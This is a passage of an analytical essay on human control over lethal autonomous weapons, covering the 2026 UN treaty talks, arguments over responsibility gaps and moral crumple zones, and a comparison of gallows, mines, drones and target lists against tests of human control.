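The American government prefers to speak of human judgement rather than control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say the appropriate level depends on the weapon and mission, and that human judgement does not require manual control. The directive also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval from senior officials before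 development and again before use.

The flexibility of the word "appropriate" is useful for weapons such as a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles, which may have to fire faster than a sailor could approve each shot. But an armed force that decides for itself what level of human control is appropriate can also lower that level when it is in a hurry.

### Geneva, half past three in the morning

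Governments have been discussing these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report containing elements of a possible future agreement. These elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures on responsibility. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, presented the report a few days later, in a session covered by the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He called the result "monumental", but Austria's delegate complained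 that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. In den Bosch explained in another UN-transcribed session that it matters who selects the targets. A drone would apparently fall outside the description if it can attack only a formation its operators have identified, but it falls inside if it can take a category such as "tanks" and work out for itself which objects to attack.

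The wording on control appears to have become weaker. A year earlier, delegates had been debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to link the word "human" to both nouns. But just before the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate referred to the text's phrase as "control and human judgment". If he quoted it correctly, a literal reading would require only the judgement to be human and could leave the control to software. He added that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. The programme of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event that week on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", which suggests that "meaningful" had already gone out of favour.

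Even so, political support for rules was broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). At the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November, a clear majority of members at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way during the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold favours a treaty and blames Russia and the United States.

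The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and members will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Russia's delegate had said in September that human control helps to ensure that weapons comply with the law, but that each state should choose its forms and methods. In practice this is close to the American position on "appropriate" judgement, and it leaves outsiders no common standard for checking any state's weapons.

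### Is the phrase any use?

Critics say "meaningful human control" is too vague for a law. The talks partly support this criticism, since governments can all endorse human control while meaning very different things by it. Defenders can reply that the laws of war already rely on similarly vague terms. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, and no treaty sets a numerical threshold for either.

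Vague standards work best where judges apply them to many cases, as English and American judges did with spring guns. Very few air strikes reach a court, so it makes sense to add requirements that an inspector could check. Human Rights Watch wanted the UN text to keep requirements that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission, and that people can deactivate it. These are sensible minimums, but they would not have changed much in Gaza, because Lavender's users could already change its threshold and, presumably, turn it off.

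Control can also become a formality. On paper, "meaningful" rules out spending only 20 seconds on each name, but an outsider can confirm that a reviewer exists much more easily than that he is thinking. An army could test its reviewers by mixing the names of known civilians into a list that cannot lead to a strike, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons that are not in the bags. If the reviewers rejected only 10 out of 50 civilians, their true rejection rate would probably be between 11% and 33%, and the army could hardly keep calling the review a safeguard.

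A harder objection to human control is that machines might make fewer mistakes. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because a robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself. This counts against human control if the machine does better alone than with a person who can overrule it. It doesn't if the machine only improves a person's aim or information, because people can control an accurate weapon as well as an inaccurate one.

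Even then, an average error rate doesn't show whether the mistakes share a cause. Suppose soldiers wrongly open fire in 2% of encounters and robots in 1%. Over 1,000 encounters, the soldiers make 20 mistakes and the robots 10. The soldiers' mistakes will have many different causes, but a single fault might cause all ten of the robots' mistakes and recur in every copy until somebody notices. This is a good reason to have people supervise the robots and be able to switch them off, though not to have a person approve each shot.

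If the robots still proved safer, requiring a human to make the decision would lead to more deaths. Supporters of human control would then need a reason other than accuracy. Some argue that a person must be answerable for every death, and others argue that people have a right not to be killed by a machine's decision.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow asks who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft bombed a column of enemy soldiers who had clearly surrendered. In his example, the aircraft did not malfunction but chose to attack for reasons of its own. A court could try the programmers, but they may have warned the army that the aircraft might choose badly, and the more it learns for itself, the less they can predict what it will do. The commander did not order the bombing and could not control it. Punishing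 the aircraft would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong. A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

One objection is that the commander is responsible for taking the risk, just as we would blame a man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground, even though he does not choose which child it bites. Sparrow anticipates this. He accepts that a commander may be responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but thinks it becomes less fair to blame him as the weapon makes more of the choices.

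The gap still seems smaller than Sparrow suggests. If the programmers warned that nobody could predict what the aircraft would do, the commander who sent it is more to blame. His offence may be recklessness, which is less serious than deliberately killing prisoners, but he is still to blame. A gap would remain if everyone had good reason to trust the weapon and it then did something no reasonable test could have revealed. Ordinary machines sometimes kill people this way too, and we usually call those deaths accidents.

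Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN expert group, welcomed a line in the group's draft stating that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. The line rules out blaming the machine, but a court would still have to decide which person was responsible, and it might choose the wrong one.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a human operator who had little control over a technology can protect it by absorbing the blame for what it did. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, even though a light on the control panel had led them to believe that an open valve was shut.

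In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had not been watching the road, but not the company. She deserved some blame, but the company had given her a job that people do badly, which was to keep watching a machine that rarely needed help.

An officer who checks targets at B.'s pace is in a similar position. If an army keeps him there mainly so that it can say a human decided, requiring human approval for every strike only gives the army somebody to blame. The tracing condition guards against this because the person to whom a strike is traced must have been able to understand the system. In Lavender's case, the strikes trace back beyond B. to the commanders who set the rules he worked under.

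### Seven machines

These accounts differ in emphasis, but together they suggest five tests for any device that kills. Somebody should understand what it will do and to whom. Somebody should choose the death and be able to choose otherwise. Somebody should see the person who is to die until the end or close to it, and be able to stop the killing if a reason appears. Somebody who had this control should answer for the result.

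| Design | Understand | Choose | See | Stop | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian's gallows, Wyoming | yes | yes, the court and the governor | yes, the sheriff | with difficulty, later not at all | yes |
| Woodbridge's gallows, Connecticut | yes | yes, the court | yes, the warden | yes, for a few seconds | yes |
| Three buttons, Tokyo | yes | yes, the court and the minister | yes, officials who attend | only until the officers press | for the order, but not for the live button |
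| Eye-controlled device, Italy | yes | yes, the patient | yes, those with her | yes, until the final activation | yes |
| Victim-activated mine | the mine, but not who will step on it | only a place | no | no | for laying it |
| Armed drone with a crew | the weapon, not always the scene | yes | yes, on video | yes, sometimes even after firing | yes, but along a long chain |
| Target list, at 20 seconds a name | hardly | in name only, once others have set the threshold | seldom | yes, by rejecting the name | the commanders more than the reviewer |

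Julian's gallows was designed to spare anyone from opening the trap, yet it does surprisingly well on these tests because Wyoming controlled Charles Miller's death very closely, from the verdict to the knot. Passing the tests shows only that people controlled a killing, and a state can fully control an execution that it should never have carried out.

The gallows does worst on stopping. How much this matters depends on how long the machine runs after the last human judgement and what might change in that time. The lack of a stop is a small defect in the gallows, because a reprieve was very unlikely to arrive in the two seconds that Julian's later prisoners waited. It is a terrible defect in a mine, which can lie in the ground for thirty years. In that time the war may end and children may start using the path to walk to school.

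The mine also shows why tracing without tracking is not enough. The soldier who laid it may have fully understood how it worked, and he may be easy to find. But the fuse responds to weight, including a child's, and not to the army's reason for laying the mine. Horowitz and Scharre's account gives a less definite answer. A trained soldier who lays tested mines in a fenced field, with no civilians for miles around, may know enough to judge that they will hit only lawful targets, at least for a few days. He cannot know this about later years unless the mines reliably stop working.

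The public can find out which minister ordered a hanging in Tokyo, so not knowing which officer opened the trapdoor makes little difference to the state's control over the execution.

Italy's device passes every test, but differently from the others, because the person it kills is the one who makes the choice. It would not pass if other people had not examined Libera's decision beforehand.

The people watching the convoy near Khod by drone had the means of control and used them badly. B. could stop any strike on his target list, but had almost no way of telling which ones he should stop. Someone who has to choose between two sealed envelopes makes a choice, but he doesn't control what he gets. To give reviewers like B. real control, an army would have to send them far fewer names or employ far more reviewers.

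### A man holding up his trousers

Some critics would object even to a weapon that passed all five tests. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that "robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings". In his view, a person must make the decision to kill and bear the moral burden of it. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, had made a similar argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). Drawing on the idea of due process, he argues that killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered the situation and judged that it justifies taking a life, so killing by a machine without that judgement would be arbitrary even if the machine always reached the correct answer.

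Both arguments require a human to judge the particular case before the killing, so neither is an objection to the automatic gallows being automatic. The jury and the governor had judged one particular boy, Miller, and the water only carried out their decisions. If software had convicted him and a hangman had then pulled a lever, Heyns and Asaro would have had good reason to object, because pulling the lever would not have supplied the missing human judgement.

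A separate complaint about dignity does apply to the gallows. As Connecticut's Board of Charities saw, such a machine can help officials evade responsibility, and a condemned man can reasonably want the people killing him to admit it. The officers in Colorado who ordered a hooded man to step onto a hidden plate were using his own legs to kill him. This objection is to concealment, so it applies less to Woodbridge's gallows, which kept an official visibly in charge.

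The argument from dignity is harder to apply in war, because soldiers seldom judge the people they kill individually. A gun crew shelling a trench may know only that there are enemy soldiers in it. If dignity requires a judgement about each person, shelling the trench violates it, as does much else that the laws of war allow. Perhaps dignity requires only that somebody judge the people in the trench to be enemy soldiers, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against the same trench can make that judgement too. The argument is therefore strongest against machines that determine for themselves who counts as an enemy, whether they are armed or only produce a list of targets.

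The dignity argument must also be justifiable to the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a woman living near the front could choose between soldiers who would wrongly shoot one civilian in fifty and robots that would wrongly shoot one in a hundred. She would very probably choose the robots, and it would be odd to tell her that her dignity required twice the risk. Asaro could answer that an accused man might also have better odds with an accurate computer than with a jury, and we would still owe him a trial. But a trial gives him a hearing, reasons and usually an appeal, none of which the woman would get from either the soldiers or the robots.

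Heyns is more convincing when he worries about losing the moment in which somebody might think again. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had an enemy soldier in range who was running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. "A man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'", he later wrote. The law allowed him to fire, so a weapon that complied perfectly with the law might well have killed the man. But soldiers' feelings are unreliable, and another soldier might have shot a prisoner out of hatred. An army could program a weapon not to fire in cases like Orwell's, but only if somebody had anticipated them.
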